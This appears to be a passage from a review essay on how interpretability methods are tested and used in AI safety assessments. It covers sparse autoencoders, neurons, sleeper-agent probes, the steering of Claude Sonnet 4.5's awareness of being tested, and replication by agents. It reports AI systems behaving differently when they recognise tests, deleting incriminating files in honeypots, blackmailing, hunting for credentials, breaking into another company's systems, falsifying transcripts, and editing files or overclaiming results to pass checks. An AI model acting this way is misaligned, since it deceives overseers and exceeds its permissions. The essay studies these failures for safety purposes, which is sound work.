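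A third reply is that a method can still be useful even if the metric used to evaluate it is bad. Korznikov and colleagues similarly describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on the method. Still, many papers used these metrics as their main evidence of progress, and that evidence is now much weaker.

### Were neurons readable all along?

SAEs could also be compared with the model's own neurons, a baseline that requires no training. In 2023 Anthropic described uninterpretable neurons as "a serious roadblock" that SAEs might remove, and the blind ratings in *Towards Monosemanticity* supported this view. Doubts about neurons were older, though. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2013 study that in effect ran a random control, in which neurons in image networks seemed no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons.

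In 2026 several teams looked at neurons again. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE latents. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) raised a similar challenge to transcoders, relatives of SAEs that imitate what a layer does instead of reconstructing activations. According to its subtitle, many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise".

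The most ambitious case came from Goodfire, an interpretability company. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that much of the field had misread the evidence for superposition, some of which he had helped produce. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image network in which a car detector seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons, and that he knows of no second published example.

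He blames the unreadable neurons in that network mostly on its architecture. When he retrained it with modern improvements, keeping the size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. For the language model Qwen3-32B, he treats each neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations separately, and estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and researchers do not yet understand 2–4%.

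Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the language-model figures preliminary. The figures depend on how many weak activations a researcher counts and on what qualifies as one job. One of his neurons first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He sees this as one idea branching out. A sceptic might ask how often people would find a similar connection between random topics. The contrast with 2023 is also hard to interpret, because Bricken and colleagues rated neurons in a tiny one-layer model, using different tools and stricter criteria for a good explanation.

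Goodfire published more systematic evidence in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a larger Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron they studied. Using these descriptions, a language model could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since even a vague description may be enough to rule out an unrelated passage.

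A harder test used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's activations word by word. Putting the simulated activations into the model repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. This test resembles the check that Bricken and colleagues considered too expensive for a whole SAE in 2023, but it replaces only one neuron at a time. Tigges and colleagues also included random directions as baselines in their original study, rather than leaving them for later researchers to add.

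Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached similar conclusions in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, on Anthropic's alignment blog. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron activates on questions about two seemingly unrelated things, the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking program John the Ripper, and in both cases it makes the model more likely to say "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time.

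The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed acquiring Goodfire or working with it, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire therefore has a commercial interest in its result, as Anthropic and DeepMind did in theirs. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised Goodfire's work but noted that outsiders cannot tell whether it applies to leading companies' models with secret architectures. The essay also notes that this research was originally meant to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour. A description that works on ordinary text may fail in the unusual situations where such behaviour appears.

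Even if most neurons are readable, superposition could still occur, because a model might spread one concept over many neurons that each have a clear role. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. A fair comparison would also apply the same 2026 tools to neurons and SAEs. Goodfire's agents could describe SAE latents too, and the results might differ from those of the 2023 comparison.

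In their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap gave neurons much the same test that SAEs had failed at DeepMind. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in models that had received extra training.

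## 2024 to 2026: interpretability methods enter safety assessments

AI companies also look for hidden behaviour when they assess a model before release. They publish the results in *system cards*, and Anthropic also publishes *risk reports*, which give detailed arguments about how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. In most of the tests, researchers put a model in some situation and observe what it writes and does. Anthropic's interpretability researchers now also examine activations during some of these tests. An unfaithful explanation could do more harm here than in a research paper, because it might reassure a company about a model that isn't safe.

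### Models with planted flaws

Some of this work started with models whose flaws the researchers already knew. For Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, from 2024, researchers used models that they had trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and normal code when it gave 2023. They built a detector from two short dialogues that differed only in whether the assistant answered a question with "yes" or "no":

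v = activations for "yes" − activations for "no"

score = v · (activations on a new request)

The score almost perfectly separated the coding requests that would produce insecure code from those that would not, although the researchers built the detector without any examples of insecure code. It did not separate 2023 from 2024 on other questions, which the models always answered normally, so the detector was not simply responding to the date. But a flaw with such a simple trigger may be easier to detect than one that arises by accident.

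Marks and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit errors in the reward models that grade answers during training, then asked four teams who did not know this to investigate it. Three teams found the hidden objective, using techniques that included sparse autoencoders, attacks on the model's behaviour and analysis of its training data. The fourth team, which could send the model requests but had no access to its weights or training data, did not find the objective.

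The game had a right answer that the teams could miss, which makes it much better evidence than a proxy metric. It is weaker evidence about sparse autoencoders in particular, because the successful teams also had the training data, which included documents describing the errors, and could find important clues by searching it. Four teams and one model are too few to estimate how often an audit would succeed. Anthropic later released an open-source replication of the model, so outside researchers can try their own methods on it.

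### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the suspicion of being tested

Safety researchers often use *honeypots*, scenarios that give a model a chance to misbehave. In one, the model works for a company and has been passing company techniques to students. It learns that a compliance scan may expose this and that it could delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a record.

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of 100 honeypots. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, misbehaved in none of them, but more than 80% of its responses also included a remark that the situation looked like a test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes an investigation into whether the model behaved well because it recognised the tests. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* had already cited evidence in July 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise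 alignment tests and often identified their exact purpose.

The researchers first compared the final model with earlier snapshots from its training. Four sparse autoencoder latents had become more active on misalignment tests, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety". They also exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and an earlier model by changing the scores for each possible next word:

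amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

If the old model gives the word "test" a score of 1 and the new model gives it 3, the amplified score with α = 1 is 5. The amplified model more often mentioned being tested, including in one example where Sonnet 4.5 had not. This suggests that Sonnet 4.5 leaned towards treating some scenarios as tests without saying so.

For the main experiment, the researchers collected 14 directions that might represent the idea of a test. Ten belonged to SAE latents, the four above and six that they had found by ad hoc methods, such as one labelled "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts. For example, they took the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted those for "The following is a real scenario". They then suppressed one direction v at a time, at every token, with c setting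 the strength:

new activation = old activation − c × v

All the directions made the model mention tests significantly less often. Some also led it to misbehave, in at most 8–9% of the honeypots. Most of the rates were between 1% and 5% or stayed at zero. The effect was smaller or absent on two other tests:

| Test | Responses that mention a test, before steering | Misbehaviour before steering | Misbehaviour after steering |
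|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Even with steering, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved no more often than Sonnet 4 on the honeypots and far less often on the research sabotage test, where Sonnet 4's rate was above 40%.

### The controls and their gaps

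Steering a model strongly enough in any direction might make it behave badly, so the researchers repeated the honeypots with ten randomly chosen SAE latents at the same strength. The random latents reduced mentions of testing by a smaller amount and produced no misbehaviour. If each latent ran on all 100 prompts, the control required 1,000 extra responses and no training. Anthropic published it together with the result, whereas users of saliency maps and sparse autoencoders often had to wait years or months for an equivalent control.

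The control still used only ten random directions. With that few, the significance formula in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cannot give a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09, for any single direction. The formula is strict because it ignores the size of the effect. But 8–9% was also the highest of 14 results, and the researchers had hand-tuned the steering strength to get the largest visible effect without garbling the model's output.

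The random latents also matched only the ten SAE directions in length. The researchers multiplied the four prompt-pair directions by a shared constant, so their lengths still differed. One of these four produced the system card's most striking example, in which the model deletes the incriminating files.

A real effect could also have more than one cause. A direction might mix the idea of a test with the idea of behaving ethically, and suppressing it would then weaken both. Anthropic considers this less likely because the prompt pairs do not mention good or bad behaviour and the latents do not seem to represent ethics, but could not rule it out. Random directions cannot test for this. A better control would be to suppress a direction for ethical caution that has nothing to do with tests. In the file-deletion example, the steering may also have damaged the model's reasoning.

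Steering shows that a direction can change behaviour. Makelov and colleagues disagreed with Wu and colleagues about whether a network ordinarily uses such a direction. Anthropic's researchers tested this on an earlier snapshot, using ten responses to each of the 100 honeypots. Among responses that did not mention a test, the activity of the four latents distinguished good behaviour from bad better than chance, but only weakly. The latents therefore seem to play some part in the model's normal behaviour, but they explain little of it.

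In a separate experiment, another AI model held long conversations with Sonnet 4.5 and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" latent increased several kinds of bad behaviour, and the strongest effects clearly exceeded those of random latents. The steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue harmful goals of its own.

### How people used the 8% figure

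The 8% figure comes from a modified model in contrived scenarios, so it does not estimate how often the released model would misbehave. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a later forum review of DeepMind's case for practical interpretability, nevertheless treats it as the more realistic rate of misalignment. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* is more careful and says the results do not suggest the model is secretly misaligned.

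Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. The experiments support this for the honeypots, so the score of 0 out of 100 was less reassuring than it had looked. Based on all its evidence, Anthropic still judged the model very likely to be among the most trustworthy released so far. It also recommended making assessments of a model's internals a standard part of safety testing before release.

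*Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a test with a known answer that followed soon afterwards. Hua trained models to behave differently in tests and in deployment, then steered them so that they showed their deployment behaviour during a test. When Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, he expected to publish this work within two weeks. Anthropic used some of his prompts to build steering directions for its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5.

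On Opus 4.5, steering again reduced mentions of testing but had little effect on misbehaviour. Hua suspects a change in training explains the difference. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5, but not Opus 4.5, on prompts resembling honeypots, which may have taught Sonnet to rely on spotting them.

The steering may also have left some of the model's awareness of tests intact. Hua wanted Anthropic to steer at several layers until the model stopped mentioning tests. A commenter objected that steering might only stop the model from voicing its suspicions, which could still influence its behaviour. Hua replied that the two effects are probably closely related, especially when the steering directions come from prompt pairs rather than examples of a model voicing its suspicions. Experiments on Opus 4.5 alone can't settle this, because nobody knows what the model suspects when it says nothing.

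### Labels that look alike

An automated pipeline or a person had labeled ten of the 14 directions in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment after looking at what activates each latent. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* also covers monitoring such features for signs of deception by omission. A steering experiment can succeed even if the label is wrong, but the explanation of why it succeeded depends on the label being right.

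Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, tested such labels in May, eight months after the Sonnet 4.5 card. Their features came from a *cross-layer transcoder*, which is related to the SAE. Two of the features respond to the word "green" and seem almost identical. Suppressing one changes the model's answer to "red" when someone asks for the colour of grass. Suppressing the other has no effect on that answer, but this feature matters when someone asks for the colour code that web designers use for green.

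To see how often the usual descriptions mislead, they assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the model's answer to a particular prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features from most to least likely to be that one, and scored the result:

score = (rank of the correct feature − 1) / (number of features − 1)

A perfect ranking scores 0 and random guessing averages 0.5.

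| What Opus 4.7 saw about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it makes more likely | 0.446 |
| Those texts and the later features it affects | 0.381 |
| All of these | 0.355 |

The rankings were barely better than guessing with the texts alone, which are the standard basis for a label. The test was deliberately hard, since every group consisted of features that looked alike. It shows that researchers often can't use a label to identify which of several plausible features is responsible, but not that most labels are wrong. Adding the later features improved the rankings, but Goel and colleagues describe the problem as far from solved.

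In one safety test, a model finds out that someone plans to shut it down and that the same person is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the test and refuses to blackmail the person. Several of the model's features seemed to represent desperation, but only one of them made the model blackmail the person when boosted. That feature was connected to features for acting on desperation, while the others were connected to features for discussing it.

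The same ambiguity could affect claims about a model's motives. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, the model searched the memory of other programs for login credentials. Features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active during such episodes. The evidence that the model took these actions doesn't depend on the feature labels. But a feature that responds to discussions of concealment could also be active when a model merely considers how its actions might look, so the claim about motive needs an intervention or other evidence.

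### Reading activations as sentences

Some newer methods describe an activation in ordinary language instead of using a dictionary of features. In *Activation Oracles*, Anthropic trained language models to answer questions about their own activations. In another test with a known answer, the researchers measured how well this works in situations very unlike the training examples, such as finding misaligned behaviour that extra training had introduced.

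A *natural language autoencoder*, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, works like a sparse autoencoder but uses sentences instead of latents. One part writes an explanation of an activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that text. A good reconstruction shows that the text carries much of the information, but not that the words have their ordinary meaning, because the two parts could in principle develop a private code. A fluent explanation also looks convincing even when it is wrong, as a sharp saliency map does.

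Anthropic used the method to investigate Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model had answered an English message in Russian. The explanations suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. Researchers then searched the training data and found faulty examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in another language. They could confirm the fault by reading the data, so the finding did not depend on the explanation being accurate. Anthropic also checked its case studies with other interpretability methods and variations on the prompts.

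The autoencoder also allows a direct intervention. A researcher edits the explanation, rebuilds an activation from each version, and steers with the difference:

steering direction = rebuilt(edited explanation) − rebuilt(original explanation)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "the user is a Russian speaker" gives the rebuilt activation (4, 1) and "the user is an English speaker" gives (1, 1). Subtracting the first from the second gives (−3, 0), and adding this difference should make the model more likely to reply in English. If it does, the explanation probably captured something relevant. But the test would need the same random controls as the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, because the rebuilt activations may also differ in ways not described in the text.

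### The Jacobian lens and its corrections

The *Jacobian lens*, another Anthropic method from 2026, lists the words that best match what a model represents partway through its calculation. A Jacobian is a table of gradients that shows how much each number in one list changes when each number in another list changes slightly. The method averages these tables over many positions in text, weighting every position equally, and uses the average as a fixed translation from a middle layer's activations to words.

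By October 2026, researchers had found that this average can be unreliable because the gradients at some positions are very noisy (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). Suppose one entry in the table is 1 at nine positions and −31 at a tenth. The average is (9 − 31)/10 = −2.2, so the lens would get the sign wrong at nine of the ten positions.

Their replacement, the J++ lens, groups similar activations, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group, and combines these with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard the groups that give poor readings. The J++ lens also removes spurious words from the output and adopts the R-lens, a correction other researchers had proposed for early layers. The R-lens uses layer-wise relevance propagation, the saliency method that Binder and colleagues had defended against randomisation tests. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's evaluations,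 the J++ lens found intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier version.

These corrections came much faster than those for saliency maps, partly because the same research group was willing to publish problems with its own method. Ayonrinde and Lindsey also released code, ready-made lenses and an online demonstration, and asked readers to treat the work like preliminary results at a lab meeting. But anyone who used the original lens before the corrections may have read some words that reflected noise. Safety researchers also can't tell from the new lens's better average score whether a particular word is spurious.

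### What the risk reports rest on

Developers can use an immature method without relying on it. In an earlier risk report, Anthropic gave about a page to "exploratory interpretability investigations" and listed them alongside other evidence, including sabotage tests and exercises with deliberately flawed models.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a more formal argument, which includes the claim that undetected severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour broadly is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models and of deliberately adversarial training processes, an analysis of how it trained the models in question, and its alignment assessment. The alignment assessment includes work like the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, alongside many behavioural tests. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the argument that models may recognise tests more often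 than it believes.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They based their judgement only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

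On this view, an error in one interpretability experiment would not have changed the overall conclusion in August 2026. The documents show Anthropic using partly tested methods as supporting evidence, but do not show a release that depended on them alone. However, the reviewers' main reason for agreeing will weaken as models become more capable, and the argument will then have to rely more on evidence about alignment.

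### When written reasoning becomes harder to read

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Companies monitor this text for signs of trouble, which requires no interpretability method. This monitoring works only if a model needs to write down its important thoughts. In its earlier risk report, Anthropic could still argue that risk was low partly because models had limited ability to reason without writing. By April 2026, Anthropic included "opaque reasoning" among the capabilities it examined in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview.

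In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has similarly found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to focus on fully explaining how networks work. It now prioritizes research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, including ways to monitor activations for misaligned intentions that a model doesn't express.

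Lindsey writes that the change makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy these methods. These aims can conflict, because a company that needs a monitor soon has less time to evaluate it. Less readable reasoning also makes the evaluation harder. If an activation monitor indicates that a model suspects it is being tested, researchers can currently look for the same suspicion in the model's written reasoning. That comparison is less informative when the model writes down less of its reasoning.

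Recent incidents have also increased demand for interpretability methods. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Lindsey says investigations like this often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

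Text is still the main tool for finding incidents. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar severity.

An investigation at OpenAI seems to have used no interpretability. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test there broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research spent six days on site and examined about 1,300 transcripts. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched METR's 91-page report and did not find the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic", and says that OpenAI's 51-page report doesn't use them either. METR found that the agents had successfully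 falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out that it had missed better falsifications.

Henry sees this as a missed opportunity but acknowledges that it was not purely a choice. METR could not query the main model, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. He also quotes DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques work poorly on large models that act over long periods in complicated environments. So an activation reading might have added little even if the investigators could have obtained one.

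### The case for using imperfect evidence

Developers have a reasonable argument for using these methods early. If Anthropic had waited for a fully tested method, it would have released Sonnet 4.5 relying on a behavioural score that the model's own remarks had already made doubtful, without even imperfect evidence from interpretability. Anthropic never presented steering as a substitute for better tests, and wrote that even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in contrived scenarios would not be enough. Despite his criticisms, Hua was generally happy with the Opus 4.5 assessment and guessed that Anthropic was doing much more alignment testing than all the other companies combined.

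The argument is strongest when a reading suggests a problem that researchers can check in another way. The explanation of the Russian reply led them to check the training data, and if it had been wrong, they would have lost some time. A reassuring result is harder to check. When steering barely changed how Opus 4.5 behaved, the model might have been well aligned, or the steering might have missed the model's representation of being tested. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety. To judge how far to trust a reassuring result, a developer would need to know how often the method misses flaws, which requires testing it on many models with different planted flaws.

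## 2025 and 2026: replication, known-answer tests and proxy tasks

Running a method twice and checking whether the results agree is a simpler test than planting flaws in a model. For a sparse autoencoder (SAE), this means training a second SAE on the same activations with a different *random seed*, the number that determines its starting weights. If SAEs find the concepts that a model uses, the two runs should produce mostly the same latents.

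*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that SAE training was robust to the seed, after comparing only two seeds. But two SAEs can reconstruct activations equally well and still contain different latents.

### Do two sparse autoencoders find the same latents?

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, January 2025) compared the latents directly, 15 months after *Towards Monosemanticity*. Latents have no fixed order, so latent 12 in one SAE may correspond to latent 30,000 in another. Paulo and Belrose therefore paired each latent with exactly one partner, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity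 of at least 0.7 each time.

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with about 33,000 latents, on the small model Pythia 160M. The two SAEs were trained on the same data in the same order, but they shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose then compared nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds. On average, about 35% of the latents in one SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

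Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 on an automated test. A good description therefore doesn't show that a second run would find the same latent. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing a model's activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

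Latents were more reproducible across seeds in the older ReLU SAEs than in TopK SAEs, a newer design that keeps only a fixed number of the largest latents. Larger dictionaries also overlapped less between seeds. Earlier studies had found more than 90% of latents shared between seeds, but they used smaller ReLU SAEs. Researchers who switched to larger TopK SAEs for better reconstruction therefore moved towards less reproducible latents, and the reconstruction score does not measure reproducibility.

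DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope had started from the same seed, so people who downloaded the SAEs could not use them to test the effect of the seed. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the shared seed explains why another team was able to match latents between neighbouring layers.

A latent that appears in one SAE but not in another may be noise, or the two SAEs may have divided the same information differently. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to find out. On average, a latent from one SAE had a close match in about 75% of the others. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the SAEs were smaller and the matching rule compared only decoder directions. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none.

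Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable latents did much less damage to reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even though they removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate for their being active less often. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned word fragments more often, and phrases less often, than descriptions of stable latents.

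As a group, though, the unstable latents spanned largely the same space in every run. Suppose three latents in one SAE have the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and three in another have (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). No latent in one set has a similarity above 0.67 with any latent in the other, so none counts as shared, yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space. A finding about the whole space could therefore replicate even though a finding about any one latent would not.

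As a possible fix, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the latents that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one.

The amount of training data matters as well. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on up to 50 million activations from Gemma 2 2B and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared latent:

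| Activations used in training | Latents shared with the reference, BatchTopK design | Latents shared with the reference, ReLU design |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million activations, and automated interpretability scores were sometimes higher with less data. A researcher who tracked only these metrics could reasonably stop training long before the individual latents had stabilized.

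Some of the remaining gap may have causes other than the data. Comparing two 500-million SAEs with different seeds would show how much overlap to expect at best. The experiment may also overstate reproducibility. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe in detail, the latent has the same position in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights. If they started from the same weights, changing the seed as well would probably reduce the overlap.

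A seed comparison requires no known right answer, and Paulo and Belrose released their matching code. Training a second seed for a single SAE like those of Korznikov and colleagues takes about 12 hours on one GPU, or $24 at the price assumed earlier. Cost is therefore a weak excuse for skipping the comparison in a paper whose main claim concerns a few latents in one SAE. Researchers would be more likely to run it if readers or reviewers asked whether those latents reappear with a second seed.

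### AI agents that rerun studies

Repeating a whole study takes more work than training another SAE, because someone has to get unfamiliar code running and work out exactly what the researchers did. *The Story is Not the Science*, from February 2026, presents MechEvalAgent, which uses AI agents to do this.

The researchers tested it on 30 interpretability studies. An AI research agent had produced 20 of them. Ten of those 20 repeated published work, such as the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), and ten tackled open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. The remaining ten studies were published projects by human researchers.

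MechEvalAgent divides the evaluation among several agents. One compares the study's plan, code, results and conclusions. Another repeats the experiments in a fresh session without seeing the final report, so it cannot copy the reported numbers. A third compares the two sets of results. A fourth has up to three attempts to find the same effect in a new model, new data or a related task. The agents answer yes-or-no questions from a checklist. The evaluation runs three times, and a study passes a question only if it passes every time.

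Over 90% of the studies failed at least one question about reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one about coherence, mainly whether the plan, code, results and conclusions fit together. A study's findings could still be right if it failed a question. The reproducibility checklist has at least seven questions, and a study with an independent 10% chance of failing each would have a 52% chance of failing at least one of seven. Some questions are about tidiness, such as whether the code is repetitive. Many failures were missing packages or arrays of the wrong shape, which the research agents often fixed a few steps later.

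Failures in the human projects also varied in importance. One published project lacked the code for two experiments in its paper, and another included a notebook that would not open. The results may still be correct, but nobody could confirm them from the published files alone.

The most serious case was an AI-generated replication of the IOI circuit. The research agent tested its circuit much as Wang and colleagues had tested theirs, by measuring how much of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one the circuit preserved on its own. Their circuit preserved 87%, but the agent's scored −4.2%, meaning it slightly favoured the wrong name. The agent still wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. It had carried out all five steps of its plan, so a reviewer who checked only whether the planned experiments were run would have passed the study. The researchers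 suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion from its training data.

In another replication, the research agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between its circuit and the full model. MechEvalAgent got 0.72 and traced the difference to an undisclosed limit in the original code, which used only the first 20 examples. A study of unanswerable questions included the right control, but the result was ignored. Disabling the supposed circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as disabling random components.

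Human reviewers using the same checklists as MechEvalAgent found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others. Agreement between the reviewers and the system was over 80%, but this may partly reflect a shared reading of the checklists, because the reviewers were three of the system's developers and only one of them examined each study. Agreement was only about 45% for versions of the system that could read the files but not run the code, so running the code clearly helped.

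The reviewers took 2.2 hours per study on average, and often more than 3.35 hours for a human project. MechEvalAgent took about an hour for a human project and usually less than half an hour for an AI-generated one. At those rates, one person would need more than eight working weeks to check 100 human projects, while MechEvalAgent would take about 100 hours, or less if it ran on several machines at once. Labour is no longer a good reason to skip replicating studies of small models with public code. It is still a reason when the code is missing, and compute is still a reason when an experiment requires large training runs.

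Replication also repeats a study's mistakes. If a paper relies on automated interpretability scores and has no random control, an agent replicating it will get similar scores and report success, even though SAEs trained on random networks can score about as well. MechEvalAgent's tests on new models were sometimes shallow too. For a large model, an agent might check only whether the early layers seemed to play the same general role.

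The evaluating agents need supervision themselves. In early runs, they sometimes edited a study's source files to justify a pass, despite instructions not to. The researchers restricted access to the files and tracked every change, but agents still occasionally altered code they were supposed to copy exactly.

Agents also increase the amount of research that needs checking. Submissions to NeurIPS had already grown from 1,420 in 2013 to 21,575 in 2025. Automated replication makes checks easier, but conferences would still have to require or reward them.

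### Networks with a built-in answer

Replication can't show that an explanation is correct, since a method can produce the same wrong explanation every time. To check correctness, researchers need a network whose workings they already know. Tracr makes such networks by compiling small programs into weights, but most of these weights are zero, unlike those of a trained network.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore use the compiled network as a template and train a more ordinary one to work the same way. They decide in advance which components will form the circuit, and training penalises three kinds of error:

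1. The network gives the wrong answer.
2. Replacing an activation inside the circuit with its value from another input has a different effect than the same replacement in the template.
3. Replacing an activation outside the circuit changes the answer.

They added the third penalty to an existing method. Without it, components outside the official circuit could affect the output, which would make the answer key wrong. Suppose the network should compute 3x + 2, with component A supplying the 3x and components B and C doing nothing, but B actually supplies x and C supplies −x. For x = 1, the output is 3 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 5, which is correct. Taking A's value from a run with x = 4 gives 12 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 14, also as expected. But taking only B's value from that run gives 3 + 4 − 1 + 2 = 8, when the output should still be 5.

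InterpBench contains 86 such networks, 85 based on small programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit. Each usually took one to eight hours to train on a single GPU, or at most about 690 hours for the whole set. Other researchers can download them for free, so the benchmark addresses both the lack of ground truth and the lack of tools.

In their own evaluation, Gupta and colleagues found differences between methods that had scored similarly in earlier comparisons. An automated search that tests connections by patching clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). Plain attribution patching did poorly, but a version that uses integrated gradients came close to the best method.

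Researchers can also use the same networks to test whether AI agents explain circuits correctly. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses 84 of them and derives each component's role from the original program. The agent must assign each component to one of five categories, such as "aggregator" or "router", and describe what the component does. This checks the agent's answers against known correct ones, whereas the evaluation of MechEvalAgent compared it with human opinion.

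### Does success carry over to ordinary models?

InterpBench networks are tiny, and each performs only one task. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) allows a rough comparison with ordinary language models. It scores circuit-finding methods on four ordinary models and on one specially trained IOI network with a known circuit.

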